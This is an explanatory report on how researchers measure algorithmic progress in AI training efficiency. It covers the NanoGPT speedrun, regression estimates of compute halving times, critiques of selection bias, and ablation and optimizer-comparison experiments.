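In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small grayscale images. The original run took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's took about 90 seconds on the processor of a MacBook Air. Almost none of this roughly 3,000-fold speedup over 33 years is algorithmic progress, because he kept nearly the same network and the same number of passes through the data.

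He then added modern methods one at a time to see how much they could have improved LeCun's result. His copy of LeCun's network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. A standard modern loss function and a newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) reduced the errors to 72. Shifting the training images by a pixel in random directions reduced them to 43, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training reduced them to 32. The last two changes needed 80 passes through the training data instead of 23, so training took almost four times as long.

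This experiment measured an accuracy gain that took somewhat more compute, so it gives no halving time. To get one, Karpathy would have had to measure how quickly the modernized network reached 82 errors. The experiment does show that a network this small could use little of the later progress. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements after these few, and a miniature version of the Transformers now common in image recognition did worse than the 1989 design. Residual connections and normalization, two inventions behind the networks in the ImageNet study, help mostly in much larger models. Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. He also had to substitute digits from a later dataset, since the original one seems to be lost, and his unmodernized copy of the network made fewer errors than the 102 LeCun had reported.

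### The race to train a small GPT-2

In 2020 OpenAI planned to keep a public list of the most efficient ways to reach fixed results in vision and translation. The nearest thing today is a contest for language models called the NanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan (2024) set up in *Modded-NanoGPT*, based on a program by Karpathy. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reaches about the same loss. Contestants can change almost anything except the stream of training and test text, and must submit enough runs to show that a record isn't luck. Karpathy's program set the first record, at 45 minutes.

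| Date | Time | Halving time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | 2 months |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 13 months |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 2 months |

The second halving time adjusts for a change in the timing rules that added almost four seconds to the January 2025 record. Progress sometimes stopped in that middle period. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when it began to fall again.

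Much of the early speedup came from catching up, because contestants in the first months mostly updated a rather old-fashioned program with techniques that leading laboratories already used. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7-fold, ideas that contestants adapted 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented 1.6-fold. Some of the borrowed tools were new, such as FlexAttention, which makes a model's attention calculations more efficient and had only just come out when it cut the record by 30%. Counting only the inventions, the halving time for training up to March 2026 is 32 months instead of 4.4.

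The most recent record raises a different difficulty. The time had fallen to 39.9 seconds by autumn 2026, and on October 28 Brunborg (2026) reported a run of 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. His method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text that lists which tokens usually follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On test passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, which occur only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens, hints reduce the loss from 3.4 or more to below 0.2. Most of the benefit, however, comes from more ordinary repeated text, such as advertisements and birthday wishes.

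By the contest's measure, this was a sixfold saving in one step. It is less clear how much it would save a developer who wants a model to reason or write programs, since looking up familiar phrases improves a prediction score but may not improve anything else. The table also needs about 50 times as much text as the January 2025 record used for training. Building it is mostly sorting and counting, which a total of floating-point operations would leave out.

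Earlier gains carried over to a larger model, at least in part. Jordan reports that the October 18, 2024 version, which was almost four times as fast as Karpathy's program, also worked when scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. Training it to match that model on a test of everyday reasoning cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. Jordan concedes that some of the contest's tricks probably won't work at scale. One that did is Muon, an optimizer invented for the third record. METR notes that the developers of the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have since adopted it.

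### Fewer operations, or faster ones

Some speedrun records reduce the arithmetic, for instance by removing a layer of the network. Others do the same arithmetic faster. For example, switching to a newer version of PyTorch, with no change to the model, cut the record from 178 seconds to 173.8. Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, tried to separate these two effects in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). With the help of AI coding tools, he estimated the number of operations behind each record and found that it had fallen almost as fast as the time. Everything else, including better use of the chips, made the runs only about 1.1 times faster over the whole contest.

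The contest's numbers for the first eight months support Gundlach's estimate. Training time fell 15-fold, and the amount of text needed fell almost 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. Gundlach suspects that execution had little room to improve because Karpathy's program was already highly optimized in 2024. His estimate predates the records of autumn 2026, in which execution probably matters more. The 39.9-second record, for example, combined a shallower network with 8-bit arithmetic and lower overhead in launching each training step.

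Gundlach spreads the saving over seven years, starting from GPT-2's release in 2019, rather than over the contest's two years. This seems the better choice for estimating the pace of research, because so many of the winning ideas predate the contest. It gives a 1.61-fold gain each year, or a halving time of about 17 months. Over the contest's two years, the same saving would give a halving time of under five months. A separate analysis by Parker Whitfill, summarized by METR, finds a similar yearly rate for operations but a much larger total speedup since 2019, 707-fold on fixed hardware. At 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, the reduction in operations accounts for a factor of 27 to 41, so faster execution would have to account for the remaining factor of 17 to 26.

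This is close to the ImageNet result of 16 months, though the tasks and the decade differ. Both comparisons hold the training data fixed and use small models. Gundlach thinks that better data, and better use of it, might cut the compute needed to match the smallest GPT-2 by another factor of ten. The compute needed would then fall about 2.2-fold a year, halving every 10 or 11 months, which is closer to the regression estimates for language models. He warns that the extra factor of ten rests mostly on anecdotal information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

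Karpathy's nanochat project also lists times for matching the largest GPT-2 on 22 tests, and it lets participants change the training data. In a January 2026 note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimated that OpenAI had spent about $43,000 training the original model, which took 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips. He could get a slightly better score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years, or a halving of the cost every nine months. By Gundlach's estimate, chips gave about ten times as many operations per dollar by then, which leaves a 60-fold saving from better algorithms, data and software, or a halving every 14 months.

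In March 2026, switching to a different dataset cut the nanochat time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* lists a later record of 1.65 hours. An AI agent found the changes that led to this record by testing variations on small models for five minutes at a time, then applied the successful ones to the full-size model.

### The cost of finding a record

Speedruns also let researchers estimate the research effort that the ImageNet study had to leave out. In a second study of the NanoGPT contest, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 worth of human labor. Halving the time takes about 69 such improvements, so it would cost around $170,000. A single run at the March 2026 record takes under a minute and a half and costs less than a dollar at Karpathy's hourly rate. The contest's halving time therefore depends heavily on how many people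 choose to compete.

AI agents can replace some of that labor with compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows few changes beyond the optimizer and its settings. They made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours of chip time, and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. If a typical run in the search was about as long as a record run, someone would have to train the model half a million times to recover the compute. A method that also worked on a much larger model could save that much compute in a single run, but the contest doesn't test methods on larger models. Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 AI models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists a best result of 2,726 steps, which closed about four-fifths of the gap between the starting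 program and the best human record.

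## Statistical estimates from published models

Retraining an old network directly measures how much compute it needs, but this is usually too expensive for large models. Researchers can instead run a regression on any models whose developers reported their release date, size, training data and score. In effect, they compare newer and older models that used similar resources, attribute any improvement to better algorithms, and estimate how much extra compute the older models would have needed to match it. Two such studies, one of image classifiers and one of language models, found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved every eight to nine months. Both appeared before 2025, and neither covers reasoning models.

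### A scaling law with a date in it

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law with separate terms for a model's size and its training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added the date to it in *Algorithmic progress in language models*:

L = E + A / (N · e^(g·t))^α + B / (D · e^(h·t))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens of training text, and t the time in years since a reference date. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited text. A and B set the size of these errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model or the text grows. The two exponentials are new. If h is 0.1, a token of text this year has the same effect as about 1.1 tokens last year, and g is the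 equivalent rate for parameters.

Since training compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at the combined rate g + h:

halving time = ln 2 ÷ (g + h)

The fit measures how fast each error term falls per year, and dividing that rate by the term's exponent gives g for size and h for text. In the study's first version, the size error fell by 0.4% a year with an exponent of 0.068, so g is about 0.06. The text error fell by 3.6% a year with an exponent of 0.040, so h is about 0.90. The halving time is 0.693 ÷ 0.96, or 0.72 years, which is 8.7 months. This result depends heavily on the very small exponents. If the text exponent were 0.08, the same yearly falls would give a halving time of 16 months.

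### Image classifiers

The method came from an earlier study of ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected over a hundred classifiers, with at most three from any paper. They left out later re-implementations, whose reported scores they found unreliable, and networks that came from an automated search. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so they used σ, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

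accuracy = σ(c + 0.159·t + 0.154·ln(compute)) × σ(d + 0.019·t + 0.063·ln(images))

The first factor is low when a network has too little compute, and the second is low when it has too few training images. Each year of progress adds 0.159 inside the first factor, as much as a 2.8-fold increase in compute would. Across repeated fits to random resamplings of the data, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

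They also concluded that over three quarters of algorithmic progress had the same effect as extra compute, and the rest the same effect as extra data. The evidence for this split is weaker than for the overall rate. Their interval for the yearly gain in data efficiency runs from −47% to 134%. Several of the best-known networks were trained on the same number of photographs, which limits what can be learned from the sample about the effect of more data. Without prior assumptions about plausible values, about 5% of the resampled fits gave unrealistic results for data.

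A halving time of nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the gap arises partly because AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target. In their calculations, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%, which they describe as a tenfold variation. Most of that variation comes from the 88% target, which is slightly above what the best networks reached without extra training data. Even the 60% target, just below AlexNet's score, gives about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the choice of target can't explain most of the gap. Erdil and Besiroglu also point to better software libraries, but a faster library doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it could matter only for networks whose compute they inferred from training time. They add that 16 months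 is well within the interval around their own estimate.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information the equation needs. The scores measure how well each model predicts text from three standard collections: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested each by how well it predicted the score of a model left out of the fit. The version they chose has no floor, because they could not estimate one from their data.

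The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from March 2024, estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The later conference version revised the preferred equation's estimate to 6.1 months and pooled all the equations to get 7.5. The headline estimate stayed at about eight months, but the interval widened to between 2 and 22 months, even though it was now a 90% interval, which would normally be narrower. The change shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of equation.

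Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding a factor that lowers the error for models of that design. In the revised fit, Transformers have about 5% less error than other models with the same resources. Loss falls so slowly with compute that an older design would have needed 9.6 times as much compute to make up the difference (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). That gain equals almost two years of progress at the average rate.

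Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from compute-optimal training, which balances model size against the amount of training text. Following the advice in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, developers had trained very large models on relatively little text, about 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a smaller model trained on more text does better for the same compute. For each compute budget, Ho and colleagues calculated the lowest loss under Kaplan's law, then the compute required to reach the same loss under Hoffmann's. The saving was 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. In their summary of the study, they equate this saving to 8 to 16 months of progress. Their main equation cannot represent a saving that grows with scale.

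### Dividing the credit

Both studies also divide the total improvement between algorithms and scaling. As with the SAT solvers, the shares depend on which change comes first, so both studies use the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. In the SAT experiment, the algorithms' share would be 55%, the average of 80% and 30%.

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes about 45% of the improvement in image classification to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5–40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share depends on the models compared. In the revised fit, algorithms account for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3.

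Algorithms account for a smaller share of progress when developers increase compute faster, even if algorithms improve at the same rate. A small share therefore doesn't mean that algorithms improved slowly. In MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, Besiroglu's preferred explanation is that algorithms kept improving at a roughly constant rate while growth in compute accelerated.

### What a 2020 result would cost in 2026

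GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took around 3.2 × 10²³ operations. At one halving every eight months, the compute needed halves nine times in six years, falling 512-fold to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. If chips also double their operations per dollar every two years, the cost in dollars falls about 4,000-fold. The table shows how much these results vary across the two published intervals.

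| Halving time | Halvings in six years | Saving | Operations needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (low end, revised) | 36 | 69-billion-fold | 5 × 10¹² |
| 4.5 months (low end, original) | 16 | 66,000-fold | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8 months (headline) | 9 | 512-fold | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 14.3 months (high end, original) | 5 | 33-fold | 10²² |
| 22 months (high end, revised) | 3.3 | 10-fold | 3 × 10²² |

The first row can't be right. Its compute is only enough to train a one-million-parameter model on fewer than a million tokens, and nobody expects such a model to match GPT-3. Ho and colleagues say they are also skeptical of the fastest rates in their interval.

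They are also cautious about extending the central estimate over long periods. It implies a 22,000-fold reduction in required compute between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in their dataset directly shows even a 10,000-fold reduction, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enormous compute. They add that the study gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model as good as a much larger one.

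### Separating the date from the compute

The hardest problem for these regressions is that newer models also tend to use more compute. Suppose each year's models in some field use ten times the compute of the previous year's, and loss falls by 21% a year. If the scaling exponent is 0.1, the extra compute accounts for the whole fall, and algorithms have contributed nothing. If the exponent is 0.05, the extra compute lowers the loss by only 11% a year. Better algorithms must then have produced the rest, and each year's algorithmic improvements were worth another tenfold increase in compute. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

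Real datasets are more varied, because some researchers train small models while others train huge ones. The training compute of the models in Ho and colleagues' dataset spans more than eight orders of magnitude, and the small recent models let a regression separate the effect of date from the effect of scale. The researchers still list the correlation between date and scale among the study's main limitations. When they fitted only the non-Transformer models, they got a similar central estimate of 8.8 months, but the interval was wide enough to include negative values.

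Another difficulty with using small recent models is that their developers are often not the ones who train the large models. The equation assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms on any given date, whether they work at a leading laboratory or a university. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

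If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes some of their algorithms' benefit to data. It then overestimates the exponent for data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. But developers with better algorithms might instead use less data, because their models are already ahead of their competitors'. That would bias both estimates in the opposite direction.

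Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the language study, and set the true halving time for data at about 18 months. The regression gave a halving time of about 50 months when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and about nine months, close to the published estimates, when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much algorithms differ between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

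There is some evidence that the published estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed in their experiments, which avoids this bias. Their results imply an exponent for data of about 0.37, while the regression gives 0.04. Whitfill's preliminary estimate is that the rate could be overstated ninefold, in which case the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

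Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had already proposed one. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, and in much of that range Hoffmann's scaling law and Kaplan's look alike, although their exponents are very different. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments also kept the algorithm fixed, and Kaplan's exponent for compute almost matches the regression's in Ho and colleagues' comparison. Controlled experiments can therefore give exponents about as small as the regression's without selection bias. This suggests that the ninefold correction is probably too large, but it doesn't show that the bias is small.

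A newer regression removes part of the problem by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. They let progress vary between three periods and found that the efficiency gains shared by all developers were 7.5-fold from the first period to the last. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 or 20 months apart, so the halving time is just under seven months, close to the older estimate.

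That is reassuring, but it doesn't fully answer Whitfill's objection. Mertens and colleagues assume that a developer's advantage stays constant, but find large differences between models from the same developer. After they account for date and compute, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. If developers choose how much compute to use with those differences in mind, the bias remains.

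### Which models researchers publish

Researchers rarely publish a model that did badly, and both of the original studies favored the better models from each paper. This selection needn't distort the estimated rate if it inflates every year's results equally. The rate would be wrong if, over time, the selection became stricter or researchers adopted more favorable ways of scoring their models. Ho and colleagues think changes in scoring are too small to matter much, because one year of progress in their fit reduces perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) by around 10%, more than they would expect from changes in test procedure.

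A simpler check was to pick a score and track the compute of models that came close to it. The halving time was 5.9 months for GPT-2's score, 6.9 for the score of Gopher, a larger DeepMind model, and 14.9 for the score of Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model. The range is wide because each trend uses only a few models. Allowing for differences in vocabulary size left the halving time at 8.0 months. Most of these checks reuse the same published results, so they test the choice of equation better than they test the sample.

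### Equal gains for every model, and better data

The equation also assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute for a tiny model as for a huge one. Ho and colleagues tested three versions in which the exponents could vary. These explained 88–91% of the variation in scores left out of the fit, compared with 91% for the version they chose. They therefore couldn't use their data to rule out the scale-dependent savings that Gundlach and colleagues later found in experiments.

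Neither study can reliably show whether progress sped up or slowed down. Erdil and Besiroglu used a constant yearly rate because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that progress was constant. Ho and colleagues compared the rates before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 but only slightly faster after the other dates. They didn't consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

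Both equations count training examples without measuring their quality. If a developer removes junk from its training text and gets the same score with half as many tokens, the regression counts this as an improvement in algorithms. The language study provides only weak evidence of how much this matters. Almost all of the progress it measures comes from using text more efficiently (h = 0.90) and hardly any from using parameters more efficiently (g = 0.06), which seems to fit a large effect from data quality. But neither rate is statistically significant alone, and resampling the data often raises one and lowers the other. Small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse the split, although the total stays fairly stable.

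Estimates of the effect of data quality differ. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach suspects that better text, at a fixed quantity, has improved efficiency two- to fourfold since GPT-2. That would halve the compute needed once or twice, whereas an eight-month halving time implies nine halvings in six years. He thinks data probably matters more for specialized tests, such as those in advanced mathematics. Mertens and colleagues' results also suggest a large effect on test scores. They estimate that Microsoft uses compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers do, while DeepSeek uses it only 2.3 times as efficiently. The most likely explanation is Microsoft's Phi models, which are small and were trained heavily on synthetic text.

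The regression also counts longer context as algorithmic progress. A model predicts the next word better if it can read more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues' rough estimate is that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from all the algorithmic progress they measured.

### How Ho sees the estimate now

Anson Ho, one of the language study's two lead authors, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. He restated the study's result as a threefold gain each year, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, and called Whitfill's objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but it made little difference to the numbers. Ho now thinks most of the progress came from better data, and much of the rest may have come from using a few older inventions at larger scales.

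Ho still believes that the compute needed for a given result falls several-fold each year, partly because of a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Based on how scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models, he estimates that the compute needed falls two- to fivefold a year, halving every 5 to 12 months.

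His best guess for all training is even faster, at tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the compute needed halves every 3.6 months, and the range for the halving time is about 2 to 12 months. Unlike the 2024 estimate, his includes post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Epoch AI's newer index of model capabilities, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also suggests a faster rate than the 2024 study.

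Ho is somewhat reassured that different approaches all find rapid progress. However, the vision and language regressions are not independent, because they use similar equations and Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both. If developers' choices about compute bias one, they could bias the other in the same way. Whitfill thinks this problem affects almost every estimate that relies on published models, and recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute or the algorithm themselves.

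## Experiments that remove or compare individual methods

Researchers can avoid the problems with published models by choosing the algorithms themselves. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed, a procedure called ablation. They were looking for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues' regression implies. In small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold saving. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs.

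### Taking a Transformer apart

The researchers trained versions of a 3.6-million-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text. They tried several learning rates for each ablation, then compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Modern method | What it replaced | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing (rescaling) values before each layer | Normalizing after each layer | 1.87-fold |
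| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09-fold |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with a "retro" one in the style of 2017, which had the old normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule. No single change halved the compute needed. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. Ablations tend to exaggerate what each part contributed, because removing one part from a design built around it does extra damage. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since the 1.33 comes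 from lines fitted to many runs and a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7.

Moving from the LSTM to the modern Transformer reduced the compute needed at this scale by a total of 7.9-fold. Other researchers estimate further reductions of about twofold from mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), threefold from better data and 1.6-fold from better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these reductions come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

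### Reading a saving off two lines

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

LSTM: loss above floor = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style Transformer: loss above floor = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

With 10¹⁶ operations, the Transformer's loss is 2.82 above the floor. Setting the LSTM's formula equal to 2.82 and solving for C gives (39.7 ÷ 2.82)^(1/0.067), or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the Transformer saves about 14-fold. The same calculation at larger scales gives much larger savings:

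| Transformer's compute | Loss above floor | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280-fold |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300-fold |

The two algorithms are the same in every row. Only the first row is close to the scale of the experiments, and the others are extrapolations.

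The modern Transformer's exponent was 0.093, close enough to the retro version's 0.089 that Gundlach and colleagues treat the later improvements as saving the same proportion of compute at every scale. But if the difference is real, the modern version's advantage nearly doubles between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations.

The second scale-dependent change was the correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to balance model size against the amount of training text. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction barely reduces the compute needed at 10¹⁸ operations but reduces it 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²², their estimate of the typical training compute for notable models in 2023. They assume that developers followed the old advice and then switched to the new, but it is unclear whether this was true for many models.

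At that 2023 budget, switching from LSTMs to Transformers trained on the old advice cuts the compute needed 352-fold, and correcting that advice cuts it another 3.7-fold. Everything else contributes 2.6-fold, which combines the measured 1.33-fold saving with the estimated twofold saving from mixture-of-experts. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes, the switch and the correction, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

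This leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the regression's estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from data, tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the fitted exponents. The gap may be larger, because their total starts from a 2012 LSTM, and if the compute needed had halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, it would have fallen about 93,000-fold.

### One set of experiments, several halving times

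According to the fitted lines, the Transformer's saving over the LSTM grows roughly as the cube root of the Transformer's compute. It therefore takes about three doublings of compute to double the saving:

measured halving time ≈ 3 × doubling time of training compute

The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, doubling every six months. At that rate, the compute needed relative to an LSTM would halve about every 18 months, even with no further inventions. If compute doubled only once a year, the measured halving time would be three years, and if compute stopped growing, measured progress would stop.

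The choice of reference matters just as much. The table below converts the savings up to 2023 into halving times at a small and a large fixed compute budget.

| Starting point | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 1.3 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2012 | 18 months (160-fold) | 11 months (3,360-fold) |
| Transformer, 2017 | 52 months (2.6-fold) | 22 months (9.6-fold) |

A small developer who already used Transformers in 2017 would therefore have seen very slow progress over the next six years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold even relative to the LSTM, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over a decade.

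The halving time also depends on the starting year. The first version of the paper extrapolated to 2025 and found a 21,400-fold saving. Forethought spreads that over the eight years from 2017, which gives a halving time of about 7 months, or 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. The same 21,400-fold saving spread over the 13 years from 2012 gives a halving time of almost 11 months.

Forethought concludes that a legal limit on the size of training runs would lose its effect more slowly than an eight-month halving time suggests, because developers under the limit would miss the savings that appear only at larger scales. It also argues that past rates may be a poor guide to what researchers could find at scales nobody has reached. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, claims that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and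 validate.

### How far the lines can be extended

The 3,360-fold total depends heavily on the difference between two small exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% in each direction while holding the losses at 10¹⁶ operations at their measured values. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, finds the case for scale dependence fairly persuasive but objects that the researchers were "heroically extrapolating" across about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM's disadvantage might shrink or grow outside the range they tested. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

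The LSTM may also have had too little tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published advice on scaling LSTMs. One setting can matter a great deal. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), which earlier researchers had recommended, raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues did check that one layer worked better than two, and they cite an earlier study of speech models in which Transformers also had the steeper line.

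Other omissions could make the total too low. All the models had a context of only 128 tokens, so the experiments couldn't measure any benefit from longer context. The twofold figure for mixture-of-experts may also be too small. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with scale, one estimating sevenfold at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, part of the saving that Gundlach and colleagues counted as constant also depends on scale.

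### Optimizers after careful tuning

Optimizers are a good test of whether published savings hold up, because researchers can swap one for another without changing the network. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, and researchers often report that their own alternatives train a model up to twice as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until nothing improved. They then estimated how much text AdamW would need to match each alternative's final loss:

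speedup = tokens AdamW needs ÷ tokens the alternative used

Much of the advantage claimed for new optimizers came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. Several earlier studies had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. For a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many inventors had claimed for their new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best ones, including Muon, adjust each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of treating every parameter separately. Their advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon's average score on ten standard tests was no better than AdamW's. The researchers predict from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion.

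They also found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, when the learning rate falls. Comparing unfinished runs can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong optimizer.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers over AdamW need not shrink as models grow. Tuning a large model exhaustively takes too much compute, so researchers carry settings over from small models, and settings that suit AdamW may not suit other optimizers. Qiu and colleagues worked out how the learning rate should change with the width of the network. They also reduced weight decay, a steady shrinking of the parameters during training, in proportion to width. Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million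 to 1.4 billion parameters under these rules, but the advantage quickly disappeared without them.

Loss depends so weakly on compute that small tuning errors can greatly change estimates of compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the estimate. Wen and colleagues adjusted only Muon's learning rate when they extrapolated its settings to their largest model, so its weight decay may have been wrong for that size.

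Some of the same researchers later reached a similar conclusion in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). They replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with this rule was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. Muon with the rule also finished with a lower loss than AdamW in a run with eight billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both optimizers by hand.

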